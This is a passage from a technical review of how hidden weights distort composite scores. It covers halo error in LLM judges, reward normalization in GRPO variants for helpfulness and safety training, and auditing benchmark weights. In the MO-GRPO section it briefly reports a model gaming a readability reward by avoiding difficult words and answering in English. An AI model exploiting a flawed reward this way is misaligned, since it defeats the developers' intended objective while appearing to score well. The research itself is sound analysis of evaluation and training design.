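where $\theta_n$ is the quality of the essay, $\alpha_j$ the severity of rater $j$, $\delta_d$ the difficulty of competency $d$, $\rho_r$ the effect of repeating the rating, and $\tau_k$ the threshold for score $k$.

The planned test compared the models' scores on the Portuguese essays with scores that pairs of trained human raters had given English essays from a collection called ASAP. Sunkavalli later had the models rate the same English essays on the same traits. By then, one provider had withdrawn its model, leaving eleven judges.

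| Comparison | Residual halo, model judges | Residual halo, human raters |
|---|---|---|
| Models on Portuguese essays, humans on English ones | 0.15 to 0.49 (mean 0.26) | 0.00 to 0.07 on set 7, 0.26 on set 8 |
| Both on English set 7 | 0.07 to 0.36 (median 0.19) | 0.36 and 0.47 |
| Both on English set 8 | 0.27 to 0.58 (median 0.37) | 0.53 and 0.59 |

In the planned comparison, the models had more halo than the humans, whose pooled average was 0.148. The difference was 0.116, just above the preset margin of 0.10. On the same essays, the result was the opposite, and no model had more halo than the more halo-prone of the two human raters.

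The planned comparison confounded differences between raters with differences in language, essays and scoring rubrics. Residual halo also depends on how the model estimates essay quality. The human ratings of the English essays were the same in both comparisons, but their residual halo rose from 0.00–0.26 to 0.36–0.59 when the calculation included the model judges.

A likely reason is that when only two humans rate an essay, the estimate of its quality includes much of what they agree on. When eleven language models are added, the estimate mostly follows their ratings. Anything the two humans share, including a good judgment that the language models miss, then remains in the humans' residuals and counts as halo. The second comparison is therefore better matched, but it may exaggerate human halo. Sunkavalli considers the question unresolved and notes that the check came after the first result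 was known.

Residual halo also misses impressions that all raters share. If every judge raises all of an essay's scores because its prose is fluent, the Rasch model gives the essay a higher overall estimate, and little of the effect remains in the residuals. This is a serious limitation when comparing AI models, because most judges may like confident, well-organized answers.

### Why honesty may be different

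The audit covers only essays, and Sunkavalli warns against applying its findings to model judges in general. *Is Halo Error a Property of the Rater* (Murphy and Anhalt, 1992) supports this warning with evidence from human raters. It found that halo was moderately stable when people rated the same performances again, but the average stability coefficient was only 0.20 when the behavior changed and 0.18 when the people being rated changed too. A judge that shows little halo on essays could therefore show a lot on chatbot answers.

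Honesty is also harder to judge than grammar or organization. A judge can find a spelling mistake from the text alone, but needs outside knowledge to spot an invented court case, and has to know what the model believed to tell a lie from a mistake. *Performance Appraisal Part 2*, an open textbook chapter, says that halo is especially likely when evaluators lack knowledge of the job. If that carries over to AI judges, halo would be worst where the judge can't check the claims, and a fluent false answer would get too high an honesty rating.

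### One criterion per request

The most direct evidence for a countermeasure comes from a follow-up test in the audit. Six cheap judges scored 125 of the Portuguese essays again, with a separate request for each competency. Their median residual halo fell from 0.31 to 0.16, and five of the six showed less halo. The test was exploratory, and less correlation doesn't by itself mean more accurate scores. But the result agrees with the crowd study, so there is some evidence that rating criteria separately reduces halo for both people and language models.

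Scoring each criterion in a separate request also prevents the order of criteria from affecting the scores. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) gave judges several criteria in one prompt and varied their order. The order had a statistically significant effect in 58 of 60 tests and changed a criterion's average score by as much as 0.80 points on a five-point scale. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) calls such interference "criteria entanglement bias" and says that every criterion added to a rubric creates more opportunities for it.

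Rating criteria separately doesn't make them independent. In UltraFeedback, GPT-4's instructions for rating instruction following covered only that criterion, but the definition of helpfulness still included accuracy. *Safe RLHF* (2023) used separate GPT-4 prompts for helpfulness and harmlessness, and its helpfulness prompt listed accurate information as the first factor. An honesty score would overlap with these helpfulness scores even if the evaluator requested it in a separate prompt. *Multi-objective Reinforcement learning from AI Feedback* (2024) collected feedback on each principle separately and still found some fairly strong correlations between principles, though sycophancy was only weakly correlated with the others.

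Rating each criterion separately adds a modest cost. Ito and Kashima paid workers 2 cents for one criterion and 5 cents for all five, so separate ratings cost 10 cents per text instead of 5. The audit's follow-up needed 3,750 requests, five times as many as scoring all the competencies together. Requests across the whole audit cost about 0.4 cents each on average, so five would cost about 2 cents per essay.

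Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, report that judging one criterion at a time multiplies the number of requests by the number of criteria but raises the cost far less. They tested three inexpensive language-model judges both ways on seven benchmarks, including HelpSteer2. Their main conclusions about accuracy and cost were the same either way, though they did not measure halo. Even with separate requests, the judges' ratings on HelpSteer2 matched the human ones only 39% to 55% of the time, while a constant prediction matched them 60% of the time. Separate judging is worth its small cost, but it doesn't correct a judge that applies the rating scale differently from people.

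### Separate raters, statistics and fact checks

An evaluator can also give each criterion to a different rater. The raters' personal impressions then act like noise and partly cancel out. In the three-criterion example, their share of the composite's variance would fall from 50% to 25%. An impression that all the raters share would keep its full effect.

Using different language models as judges may not prevent shared impressions. Rao and Callison-Burch compared their judges with Jev, a classifier-like model that scores rubrics. On the errors about which Jev was most confident, the language models gave the same wrong answer 96% of the time, compared with an expected 50% if their errors were independent. These errors may not be halo effects, but they show that judges from different companies can make the same mistakes.

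Statistical correction works best when the evaluator can measure the unwanted influence. *LLM-Powered Benchmark Factory* (2025) found that harder questions led to longer samples and longer analyses by the judge, which lowered the judge's faithfulness ratings. The researchers included analysis length in a regression so they could compare systems as if the judge's analyses were equally long. An evaluator could adjust honesty ratings for answer length or formatting in the same way.

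An overall impression is harder to remove because nobody measures it directly. Subtracting the common factor from GPT-4o's Arena-Hard ratings would remove the influence of style, but also 65% of the variance in correctness. Ito and Kashima instead built a model in which each worker forms an impression of a text, which then affects all five ratings. They measured the rank correlation between the model's estimates and the average of 100 single-criterion ratings. For reviews rated by ten workers, the correlation for general quality rose from 0.314 without the impression term to 0.537 with it. A fuller version, which also assumed equal variance across criteria, reached 0.602. For profiles, the fuller version raised the correlation for general quality from 0.736 to 0.822, but lowered it for the "overall" criterion from 0.582 to 0.382.

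Checking facts is a better solution to halo effects in honesty ratings than correcting graders' impressions. An evaluator can extract the claims from an answer and have a grader compare each one with a reference, without seeing the rest of the answer, so that polished prose doesn't influence the rating. To check whether a model admits uncertainty, the evaluator can compare its stated confidence with how often it is right. These checks need questions with known answers, and they miss answers that mislead by leaving something out, so some honesty ratings will still depend on judgment.

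An evaluator can measure the halo effect on honesty ratings by having the judge rate both the original and an edited version of each answer. The edited version has a clearer structure and a more confident tone, but makes the same claims and states the same uncertainty, so its honesty rating should not change. If the edit raises helpfulness by one point and honesty by 0.3, about 30% of the helpfulness gain has carried over into the honesty rating.

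## Hidden weights when the combined score is a training reward

Developers can also train a model on a composite score, and the hidden weights then affect how the model behaves. In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers to a prompt, a scoring program gives each answer a number called a reward, and the training algorithm makes answers with higher rewards more likely. Developers who want a helpful and harmless model can score each answer on both criteria and use the weighted sum as the reward.

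The algorithm learns from differences between sampled answers, so effective weights work as they do on a leaderboard, with answers in place of models.

Suppose the two rewards are uncorrelated and have equal nominal weights, and their standard deviations among the sampled answers are 2.0 for helpfulness and 0.2 for harmlessness. The variances are 4 and 0.04, so helpfulness has an effective weight of 99% and harmlessness 1%. If the rewards are normally distributed and the algorithm compares two answers at a time, the more helpful answer has the higher total in 97% of pairs, and the more harmless answer in 53%, close to the 50% expected by chance.

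Adding two rewards one for one could be a deliberate choice, but reward units are often arbitrary. *Two is better than one* (2026) combines a reward for agreeing with the model's other answers, which ranges from 0 to 1, and a reward for the model's confidence, which has a scale that depends on the model's vocabulary size. When the researchers added the two without rescaling, the confidence reward had about ten times as much influence on the training update as the agreement reward, and the model's accuracy suffered.

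### Group relative policy optimization

Shao and colleagues introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO) in 2024, and it is now one of the standard algorithms for training language models. With several rewards, developers usually apply it to each prompt as follows:

1. Sample a group of answers from the model.
2. Score each answer on every criterion and add up the weighted rewards.
3. Subtract the group's mean total from each total.
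4. Divide the results by the standard deviation of the group's totals.

The result is the answer's advantage. The algorithm makes answers with positive advantages more likely and answers with negative ones less likely, and larger advantages cause larger changes. If $r_{ij}$ is the reward of answer $j$ on criterion $i$, $\bar r_i$ the group's mean on that criterion and $\sigma_C$ the standard deviation of the totals, the advantage is

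$$A_j = \frac{\sum_i w_i\,(r_{ij}-\bar r_i)}{\sigma_C}$$

The following invented group has the standard deviations from above, 2.0 and 0.2. The last column shows the result when the algorithm converts each reward to z-scores before adding them.

| Answer | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Total | GRPO advantage | Sum of z-scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful, safer | 7 | 0.9 | 7.9 | 1.09 | 2 |
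| Helpful, less safe | 7 | 0.5 | 7.5 | 0.90 | 0 |
| Unhelpful, safer | 3 | 0.9 | 3.9 | −0.90 | 0 |
| Unhelpful, less safe | 3 | 0.5 | 3.5 | −1.09 | −2 |

Under GRPO, the helpful but less safe answer gets almost as much encouragement as the answer that is good on both criteria. Scale affects the result in step 2, when the algorithm adds rewards with different spreads. Step 4 can't correct this because it divides both rewards by the same number, 2.01. *BalCapRL* (2026), a paper on training models to caption images, proves that, in general, an answer's rewards affect its GRPO advantage only through their weighted sum.

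*CorrGRPO* (2026) points out that the divisor contains the variance of every reward and the covariance of every pair, so a reward with a large scale can dominate it. The paper replaces the covariances with correlations but keeps the raw total in the numerator. Within a group, this changes the size of the update but not the rate at which one reward trades off against another.

Dividing by the group's standard deviation does change how much different prompts count. If all answers to a prompt are equally helpful and differ only in harmlessness, the standard deviation is 0.2, and dividing by it makes the advantages as large as on any other prompt. A reward with a tiny nominal weight can therefore have a large effect wherever the other rewards tie. If half of the answers get a bonus of 0.01 and nothing else differs, their advantages are 1 and the others' are −1, the same as with a bonus of 100.

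*The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) reports such a problem in AI agents trained with a small extra reward for prediction. The nominal weight limited how much the extra reward could change an episode's total reward, but the extra reward could still dominate the advantages, which reached magnitudes of 5 to 9. The nominal weight mattered only when the extra reward and the rest of the reward varied by similar amounts.

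### MO-GRPO

The obvious remedy is to normalize each reward within the group before adding, as in the last column of the table. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, proposed this and worked out how strongly each reward correlates with the advantage. Under GRPO with equal weights and very large groups, the correlation for reward $i$ is

$$\frac{\sigma_i^2 + \sum_{j \neq i}\text{Cov}(r_i, r_j)}{\sigma_C\,\sigma_i}$$

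For uncorrelated rewards, the correlation between reward $i$ and the combined reward is $\sigma_i/\sigma_C$, or 0.995 for helpfulness and 0.10 for harmlessness in the example. If the algorithm normalizes the $K$ rewards before summing them, each of these correlations becomes $1/\sqrt{K}$, or 0.71 for two rewards.

Ichihara and colleagues conclude that all the rewards then contribute evenly. With three or more rewards, correlations between them can still make their contributions uneven, as happens with z-scores on a leaderboard. In the earlier example where only helpfulness and honesty are correlated, at 0.7, each of those two would have a correlation of 0.81 with the advantage, while harmlessness would have a correlation of 0.48.

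The experiments compared MO-GRPO with GRPO and with Dr. GRPO, a variant that omits the final division. In a simulated choice among 50 actions, three rewards measured each action's value with noise of very different sizes (standard deviations of 10, 1 and 0.1). GRPO and Dr. GRPO learned slowly or not at all from the two less variable rewards, while MO-GRPO improved all three. This test favoured equalizing because the most variable reward was also the least accurate.

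The translation experiments are more realistic. The models had to translate English into easily readable Japanese, with one reward for accuracy (BLEURT) and a more variable one for readability. These are the results for Llama-3.2-3B, with GPT-4o-mini judging the translations against those of the original model:

| Method | Accuracy | Readability | Win rate against the original |
|---|---|---|---|
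| Original model | 0.65 | 0.67 | 50% |
| GRPO | 0.60 | 0.90 | 35.6% |
| Dr. GRPO | 0.63 | 0.77 | 42.6% |
| MO-GRPO | 0.66 | 0.69 | 68.8% |

The model trained with GRPO raised its readability score by avoiding difficult Japanese words, and eventually by answering in English. The same happened with translation into Chinese, where 68.7% of the GRPO model's outputs were not in Chinese, compared with 5.6% for MO-GRPO.

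Ichihara and colleagues closed most of that gap by adding a large penalty for answers in the wrong language to the readability reward. The share of such answers fell to 1.2% for GRPO and 0.6% for MO-GRPO, and the win rates were 71.5% and 74.0%, respectively. The hidden weight made the flaw in the original readability reward much more damaging, but the flaw came from the reward's design.

A third experiment combined a general quality reward with a conflicting reward for keeping answers close to a reference length. GRPO raised a Qwen model's quality score from 5.55 to 5.81 and lowered its length score from 0.42 to 0.36. MO-GRPO barely changed either score, ending at 5.51 and 0.44. Ichihara and colleagues consider this the right outcome when two important rewards conflict. But a developer who would give up 0.06 points of length score for 0.26 points of quality would prefer the GRPO model, and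 normalization doesn't determine which preference is right.

### GDPO and two binary rewards

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, also normalize each reward first, but for a different reason. They show that GRPO can give the same advantages to groups with quite different rewards. Suppose an answer earns one point for being helpful and one for being harmless, and the algorithm samples two answers:

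- The first answer earns nothing and the second earns one point. The totals are 0 and 1, their distances from the mean are −0.5 and 0.5, and the standard deviation is 0.71 (dividing by the number of answers minus one). The advantages are −0.71 and 0.71.
- The first answer earns nothing and the second earns both points. The totals are 0 and 2, the distances are −1 and 1, and the standard deviation is 1.41. The advantages are again −0.71 and 0.71.

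*When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) notes that with two answers, dividing by the standard deviation keeps only the sign of the difference between their rewards. If the algorithm normalizes each reward separately, the advantages in the first group are still −0.71 and 0.71, because the tied reward contributes nothing. In the second group, both rewards contribute, so the advantages are −1.41 and 1.41.

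Liu and colleagues also claim that GDPO distinguishes three answers that earn one point each, two of them for the first criterion and the other for the second. This seems to be a slip. Each answer earns exactly one of the two rewards, so the rewards have the same standard deviation and each answer's two z-scores cancel. All three advantages are therefore zero, as under GRPO.

GDPO applies the nominal weights after normalizing, then rescales the advantages across the whole batch of prompts. Rescaling keeps the size of the updates stable without changing the exchange rates between rewards. *AgentDoG 1.5* (2026) used GDPO to train a model that judges the safety of AI agents, with weights of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3 for three parts of the judgment. If those parts were uncorrelated, their effective weights, measured as shares of variance, would be 26%, 47% and 26%, because variance depends on squared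 weights.

The main tests of GDPO used correctness, format and length rewards. In one, Qwen2.5 models learned to call software tools, with a correctness reward from −3 to 3 and a format reward of 0 or 1. Over five runs, the smaller model averaged 32.8% accuracy and 80.7% correct format with GDPO, compared with 30.2% and 76.3% with GRPO. When trained using GRPO without the final division, it reached 29.3% accuracy but never produced the correct format.

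That division doesn't change the relative weight of correctness and format, so the weighting can't explain the drop from 76.3% to zero. The drop more likely happened because the division enlarges the updates on prompts where the answers differ only in format.

The mathematics training rewarded correct answers and staying within 4,000 tokens (word fragments). On AIME, a hard competition, the smallest model scored 29.4% after GDPO and 23.1% after GRPO. It had scored 29.8% before training, so the main gain from GDPO was shorter answers with almost no loss of accuracy. GDPO's other results were mostly better than GRPO's, but on AMC, another competition, Qwen3-4B scored 84.3% with GDPO and 85.2% with GRPO. In coding, with three rewards, pass rates were about equal, but GDPO's programs had fewer bugs and its answers exceeded the length limit less often on all four tests.

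### Rewards that ignore their nominal weights

Even after normalization, a nominal weight may have little effect on what the model learns. Liu and colleagues kept the weight of correctness at 1 and lowered the weight of length from 1 to 0.75 and 0.5. The share of overlong answers on AIME changed by at most 1.3 percentage points, and not always in the expected direction. It clearly rose only when the weight was lowered to 0.25. Keeping answers short is much easier than solving competition problems, so the model learned it first regardless of the weight.

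Granting the length reward only to correct answers worked better. The AIME accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter model trained with GDPO rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, and the share of overlong answers rose from 0.2% to 12.3%. Changes in the weights also had more predictable effects. The equivalent for safety would be to reward helpfulness only if the answer is harmless, which would prevent a model from earning reward by helping with a dangerous request.

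Meta avoided a weighted sum in *Llama 2* (2023), before GRPO existed. It trained separate reward models for safety and helpfulness and used only one of the two scores for each answer. It used the safety score if the prompt was tagged as likely to draw an unsafe answer or if the safety score was below 0.15. Otherwise, it used the helpfulness score.

That threshold flagged 55% of the unsafe answers in Meta's test set, and 89% of the answers it flagged were unsafe. An unsafe answer it missed would be scored on helpfulness alone unless the prompt was tagged.

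Meta rescaled the chosen score by converting it to log-odds and then "whitening" it, which normally means turning it into a z-score. Meta said it did this to stabilize training and to balance the reward against a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. The rescaling therefore set the weight of the reward relative to that penalty, but not the weight of safety relative to helpfulness, because those two scores were never added together.

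### When equalizing spreads does harm

Dividing by a small standard deviation also magnifies noise, as it does on a saturated test. In *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) model each reward as the answer's true quality plus random error. If true quality has a standard deviation of 0.1 across the answers to a prompt and the error has a standard deviation of 0.2, error makes up 80% of the variance. After division, that prompt still has as much influence as one with real differences between its answers. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that the minimum noise in the update is inversely proportional to the reward's variance, so halving the standard deviation quadruples that minimum.

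Li, Zhang and colleagues tested this by training Llama-3.1-8B with a reward model, whose scores are continuous and often close together. When they removed the division from ordinary GRPO, the model's win rate on AlpacaEval, a test of general instructions, rose from 48.7% to 52.6%. In creative writing it rose from 61.1% to 68.1%, and the answers became slightly more varied. The division made little difference for mathematics problems with a reliable reward of 0 or 1.

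These experiments concern dividing a single or already combined reward, but normalizing each reward separately can make the problem worse. If the harmlessness reward's standard deviation of 0.2 is entirely error, that error accounts for 1% of the variance of the raw total, but half of the variance after separate normalization.

Normalizing binary safety rewards has both a benefit and a danger. If one of 16 answers is unsafe, its z-score for harmlessness is −3.9. If the answers are evenly split between helpful and unhelpful, their z-scores for helpfulness are −1 and 1. Being safe is then worth about twice as much as being helpful in this group, so training continues to discourage rare failures. But if the safety classifier flags a harmless answer by mistake, that answer gets the same −3.9.

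According to *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (Davis and Recht, 2025), with one binary reward and large groups, dividing by the standard deviation makes the algorithm maximize $\arcsin\sqrt{p}$ instead of the success rate $p$. This function is steepest near 0 and 1, so a percentage point gained at 98% counts 3.6 times as much as one gained at 50%. On the log-odds scale, it would count 12.8 times as much. Davis and Recht see no general reason to prefer any such transformation to the plain success rate, and expect the best choice to depend on the task.

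Equalizing can also give minor rewards too much weight. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning, summarizes four attempts to normalize every reward separately, the first with five rewards. None beat the guide's existing method, which the guide attributes to the other rewards diluting the signal for correct answers. With five uncorrelated rewards and equal weights, correctness would have an effective weight of only 20%. The evidence is weak because it comes from run logs rather than controlled experiments, and one attempt ran out of memory. But Ichihara and colleagues also acknowledge that equal weights can be wrong for rewards with different priorities, such as safety and style.

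Equalizing therefore makes most sense when the rewards are reliable, equally important, and differ in spread mainly because of their units. Multiplying the rewards together, as Li, Zhang and colleagues did with quality and diversity, avoids having to choose a scale. Scaling one reward by ten multiplies every product by ten and leaves their order unchanged. But adding a constant to one reward can change the order, so the choice of zero point becomes a hidden weight.

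### Weights that drift during training

As the model learns, the spreads of the rewards change, and so do their hidden weights. *SAW* (2026) found that when a model learned to call tools under GRPO with equal nominal weights, the correctness reward levelled off quickly while the format reward kept changing. It proposes adjusting the nominal weights according to the stage of training.

Suppose safety training makes the sampled answers more alike, so that the standard deviation of harmlessness falls from 0.2 to 0.1, while that of helpfulness stays at 2.0. The consequences depend on the scaling:

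| Scaling | Helpfulness points per harmlessness point | Effective weight of harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1, then 1 | 1%, then 0.25% |
| Standard deviation of each group | 10, then 20 | 50%, then 50% |
| Standard deviation at the start of training | 10, then 10 | 50%, then 20% |

Normalizing within each group keeps the effective weights equal by doubling the number of helpfulness points that one harmlessness point is worth. That number can also vary from prompt to prompt, because each group has its own standard deviations. Fixing the scale at the start of training keeps the number constant, as a fixed reference point does on a leaderboard.

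*Quark Medical Alignment* (2026) used a fixed scale to train a medical assistant because the means and variances of the rewards fluctuated sharply early in training and made the updates unstable. Before training, the developers collected many answers from the starting model, and they used the reward statistics from those answers throughout. Ichihara and colleagues similarly normalized translation rewards with means and variances from an older dataset. This also prevented the model from exploiting the readability reward, though MO-GRPO scored slightly better. They concluded that a reasonable scale matters more than normalizing within each group, but warned that a scale from one kind of text may not suit another.

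### Helpfulness and safety rewards

The most direct test with helpfulness and safety rewards suggests that equalizing their spreads achieves little by itself. Fang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *ORPG*, trained a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters on both rewards and averaged the results over three sets of prompts and three training runs:

| Method | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 5.107 | 6.411 |
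| GDPO | 5.174 | 6.435 |
| ORPG | 5.589 | 6.904 |

GDPO's advantage over GRPO is 0.067 points on helpfulness and 0.024 on harmlessness, and the second figure is smaller than the variation between runs.

Equal spreads don't guarantee equal influence, because the model may learn more easily from one reward than from the other. In the extreme case, a purely random reward has the same spread as any other after normalization, but it pushes the model in a different direction each time, so its effects cancel out on average. Fang and colleagues therefore compare the rewards at a later stage, by calculating a separate gradient for each one, which is the change in the model's parameters that would raise that reward fastest. If one gradient is nine times as long as the other, adding them produces an update determined mostly by the longer one.

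ORPG moves this ratio part of the way towards its square root, which would be three to one here. The adjustment is larger when the two gradients agree more closely in direction. If they conflict, ORPG removes the part of each that works against the other. Most of the improvement comes from balancing the gradients' lengths. Without that step, helpfulness fell by 0.378 points and harmlessness by 0.193. Without the step that handles conflicts, they fell by only 0.026 and 0.045.

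The two gradients also rarely conflicted in these runs, so one reward could dominate the other without any visible trade-off between helpfulness and safety.

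## Checking and correcting the weights of an existing score

Anyone who has a leaderboard's criterion scores and totals can work out how much each criterion counted, without help from its makers. The audit has six steps:

1. Recover the formula. If the makers haven't published it, regress the composite on the criterion scores. A poor linear fit suggests a cap, clipping or a product.
2. Find the most that each term can add to the total. This check would have exposed the scale error in the CODS 2025 competition.
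3. Compute the exchange rates in raw points.
4. Compute the effective weights and compare them with the nominal ones.
5. Repeat step 4 with single models removed and with plausible newcomers added.
6. Attach an uncertainty to the effective weights, especially if the table lists few models.

The regression in step 1 gives each criterion a coefficient $c_i$, which equals $w_i/b_i$, the nominal weight divided by the range or standard deviation used for rescaling. The table alone can't separate the two, but the coefficients are enough for steps 3 and 4:

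$$t = \frac{c_i}{c_j}, \qquad e_i = \frac{c_i\,\text{Cov}(x_i, C)}{\text{Var}(C)}$$

The auditor needs the makers' bounds only to recover the nominal weights.

### An audit of StoreBench

*StoreBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that run a store, weights business results at 0.7, reliability at 0.2 and continuity at 0.1. It lists seven models' total scores under these weights and under a second set (0.5, 0.4 and 0.1), as well as their scores for business results alone.

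Those three columns are enough to recover the other two scores. Moving 0.2 of the weight from business to reliability raises DeepSeek-V4-Pro's total from 0.700 to 0.748, so its reliability score must be 0.048/0.2 = 0.24 above its business score. The business score is 0.614, so reliability is 0.854, and continuity must be about 0.99 for the total to be 0.700. The same calculation gives continuity scores between 0.98 and 1.01 for all seven models. Given the rounding in the published figures, they could all be exactly 1.

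The effective weights below come from these recovered scores and are not in the paper.

| Component | Nominal weight | Business points per point | Effective weight | Without Muse Spark 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business | 70% | 1 | 87% | 89% |
| Reliability | 20% | 0.29 | 13% | 11% |
| Continuity | 10% | 0.14 | 0% | 0% |

Continuity has no effect on this ranking because all seven models score the same on it. But adding an eighth model with average business and reliability scores and a continuity score of 0 would raise continuity's effective weight to 12%.

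Removing each of the seven models in turn gives business an effective weight between 86% and 89%. The jackknife, a standard method for small samples, turns these results into a standard error:

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{n-1}{n}\sum_{m=1}^{n}\big(e_{(m)}-\bar e\big)^2}$$

Here $e_{(m)}$ is the effective weight calculated without model $m$, and $\bar e$ is the average of these values. For business, the standard error is about 2 percentage points, so the gap between the effective weight of 87% and the stated weight of 70% is not due to any single model.

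The jackknife doesn't show how adding a new kind of model would change the weights. For models A to D, removing any one of them keeps the effective weight of harmlessness in the raw total between −0.18 and −0.16, but adding model E raises it to 0.61. Step 5 should therefore include adding hypothetical models as well as removing existing ones. Errors in the test scores are a separate source of uncertainty. If the table gives standard errors, the auditor can repeatedly add random errors of that size to the scores and see how much the effective weights vary.

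*StoreBench* also checks its own weights and finds the ranking stable, except that GPT-5.6 Sol overtakes Gemini 3.8 Flash when reliability gets more weight. But the recovered business and reliability scores have a correlation of 0.90, so almost any positive weights would give a similar order. A stable ranking therefore doesn't show that the chosen weights are right. In the CODS competition, where the two tracks were nearly uncorrelated, Patel and colleagues found an average rank correlation (Kendall's tau) of only 0.61 between the official ranking and their 80 alternatives, though some of those alternatives were extreme.

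### Three regressions for each criterion

To split a correlation ratio into a criterion's own part and its correlated part, Becker and colleagues use three regressions:

1. Estimate the correlation ratio $S_i$ by fitting a curve that predicts the composite from the criterion.
2. Predict the criterion from all the other criteria and keep the residual $z_i$, the part that they can't predict.
3. Repeat step 1 with $z_i$ in place of the criterion. The result is the criterion's own part, $S_i^u$.

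The correlated part is the difference, $S_i^c = S_i - S_i^u$. Becker and colleagues mainly fit the curves with Gaussian processes, which use a range of possible curves and so provide error bars. For large datasets they use splines (smoothly joined polynomials) instead, because the computing time of Gaussian processes grows with the cube of the number of observations.

With straight lines, the own part of a criterion in a weighted sum has a simple formula, because the residual is uncorrelated with every other criterion:

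$$S_i^u = \frac{w_i^2\,\text{Var}(z_i)}{\text{Var}(C)}$$

In the three-criterion example with equal weights, where helpfulness and honesty have a correlation of 0.7 and harmlessness is uncorrelated with both, the results are as follows:

| Criterion | Correlation ratio | Own part | Correlated part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.66 | 0.12 | 0.54 |
| Honesty | 0.66 | 0.12 | 0.54 |
| Harmlessness | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0 |

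Harmlessness has the smallest correlation ratio but the largest own part. An evaluator who removed it would lose information that the other two scores don't contain. If the evaluator removed honesty instead, the helpfulness score would still contain much of the same information.

StoreBench's reliability score is a more extreme case. Its correlation ratio is 0.85, but its own part is only 0.004. Ranking the seven models by business score alone gives the published order.

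### Searching for weights that reach a target

Becker and colleagues also search by computer for weights that give each criterion its intended importance. They rescale the correlation ratios to add up to 1, then minimize the sum of squared differences between these and the published weights. The search method, Nelder–Mead, tries sets of weights and moves towards the better ones. A solution isn't guaranteed to be found or to be unique, but the search always found a solution in their tests. COINr, a free package for the statistics language R, includes a version that uses ordinary correlations.

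The three case studies are country or environmental indices:

| Index | Compared units | Published weights | Rescaled correlation ratios | Weights that reach the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resource Governance Index | 58 countries | 0.2, 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.21, 0.30, 0.28, 0.21 | 0.12, 1.30, −0.46, 0.05 |
| Good Country Index | 125 countries | 1/7 each | 0.02 to 0.24 | Two of seven are negative |
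| Water Retention Index | 4,789 drainage basins | 0.2 each | 0.10 to 0.31 | 0.17, 0.29, 0.10, 0.14, 0.28 |

The search worked well for the Water Retention Index, whose criteria are only weakly correlated. Moderate changes to the weights gave each of the five criteria a share of exactly 0.2.

In the Resource Governance Index, which rates how openly countries manage oil, gas and minerals, the reporting practices component is meant to count twice as much as each of the other three. But the components correlate with one another at 0.41 to 0.82, and the search could reach this target only by giving safeguards and quality controls a weight of −0.46, so that a country would lose points for better safeguards. When Becker and colleagues ruled out negative weights, the search put almost all the weight on reporting practices, and its share was still 0.37, below the target of 0.40.

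They take this as a sign that the other three components could be left out. That conclusion seems too favorable to the method, since under the new weights South Africa fell 31 places in the ranking of 58 countries and Algeria rose 18. The other components evidently contained information about these countries that reporting practices did not.

The Good Country Index measures what countries contribute to the rest of the world. Its component for international peace and security correlates negatively with the other six and had a rescaled correlation ratio of 0.017 instead of the target of 0.143. The search reached the target by giving peace and security a negative weight, so countries would score higher by contributing less to peace. This counts as success because a correlation ratio ignores the direction of a relationship. Becker and colleagues advise against applying such weights blindly and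 recommend using the search to learn about an index.

### Targets that no positive weights can reach

Paruolo and colleagues had already shown in 2013 why the search runs into negative weights. They used straight-line fits, for which there is an exact solution. Suppose the makers want the correlation ratio of criterion $i$ to be $z_i^2$ times that of criterion 1. The weights that achieve this are

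$$w^* = \frac{\Sigma^{-1}g}{\mathbf{1}'\Sigma^{-1}g}, \qquad g_i = z_i\,\frac{\sigma_i}{\sigma_1}$$

where $\Sigma$ is the table of all variances and covariances, $\sigma_i$ is the standard deviation of criterion $i$, and $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones. The target fixes how strongly each criterion correlates with the composite relative to the others. That in turn fixes the covariances $\Sigma w$ up to a common factor. Multiplying by the inverse of $\Sigma$ gives the weights, and the denominator makes them add up to 1.

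This is the only solution in which every criterion correlates positively with the composite, so if it contains a negative weight, no set of positive weights reaches the target. Paruolo and colleagues applied the formula to five of their six indices, and four needed negative weights. The exception was the Sustainable Society Index, even though its weights and correlation ratios had differed the most. That index was meant to make "sustainable world" and sustainable use of resources each twice as important as each of the other three criteria, and it would have done so if their weights had been 0.41 and 0.16 instead of 0.29 each.

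If a score has only two criteria, with positive weights and a positive correlation of $\rho$, neither criterion's correlation ratio can be more than $1/\rho^2$ times the other's. For business and reliability in StoreBench, that limit is 1.24. The stated weights of 0.7 and 0.2 suggest a ratio of 3.5, well above the limit.

The same target is reachable if importance means effective weight. Investors solve this problem when they want each asset to contribute a chosen share of a portfolio's risk. When the measure of risk is the standard deviation, an asset's share of the risk is exactly its effective weight. *Risk Budgeting Portfolios* (2022) shows that exactly one set of positive weights produces any given positive shares, as long as no mix of the assets is free of risk. *Constrained Risk Budgeting Portfolios* (2019) adds that the shares can't include zero, because the solution might no longer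 be unique. *Some general results on risk budgeting portfolios* (2026) gives an algorithm that finds the weights directly.

If continuity is left out of StoreBench, nominal weights of 0.65 for business and 0.35 for reliability would give effective weights in the ratio 7 to 2. The claim that the data make this target impossible is therefore about one measure of importance, not about the composite.

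### Equal importance by two measures

Even when both targets are reachable, they call for different weights. In the three-criterion example, all scores have a variance of 1. Let helpfulness and honesty each have the weight $a$ and harmlessness the weight $c$. The effective weights are equal when

$$1.7a^2 = c^2, \quad\text{so}\quad c = 1.30a$$

and the correlation ratios are equal when

$$1.7a = c$$

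| Goal | Nominal weights | Effective weights | Correlation ratios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal nominal weights | 0.333, 0.333, 0.333 | 0.39, 0.39, 0.23 | 0.66, 0.66, 0.23 |
| Equal effective weights | 0.303, 0.303, 0.395 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.57, 0.57, 0.33 |
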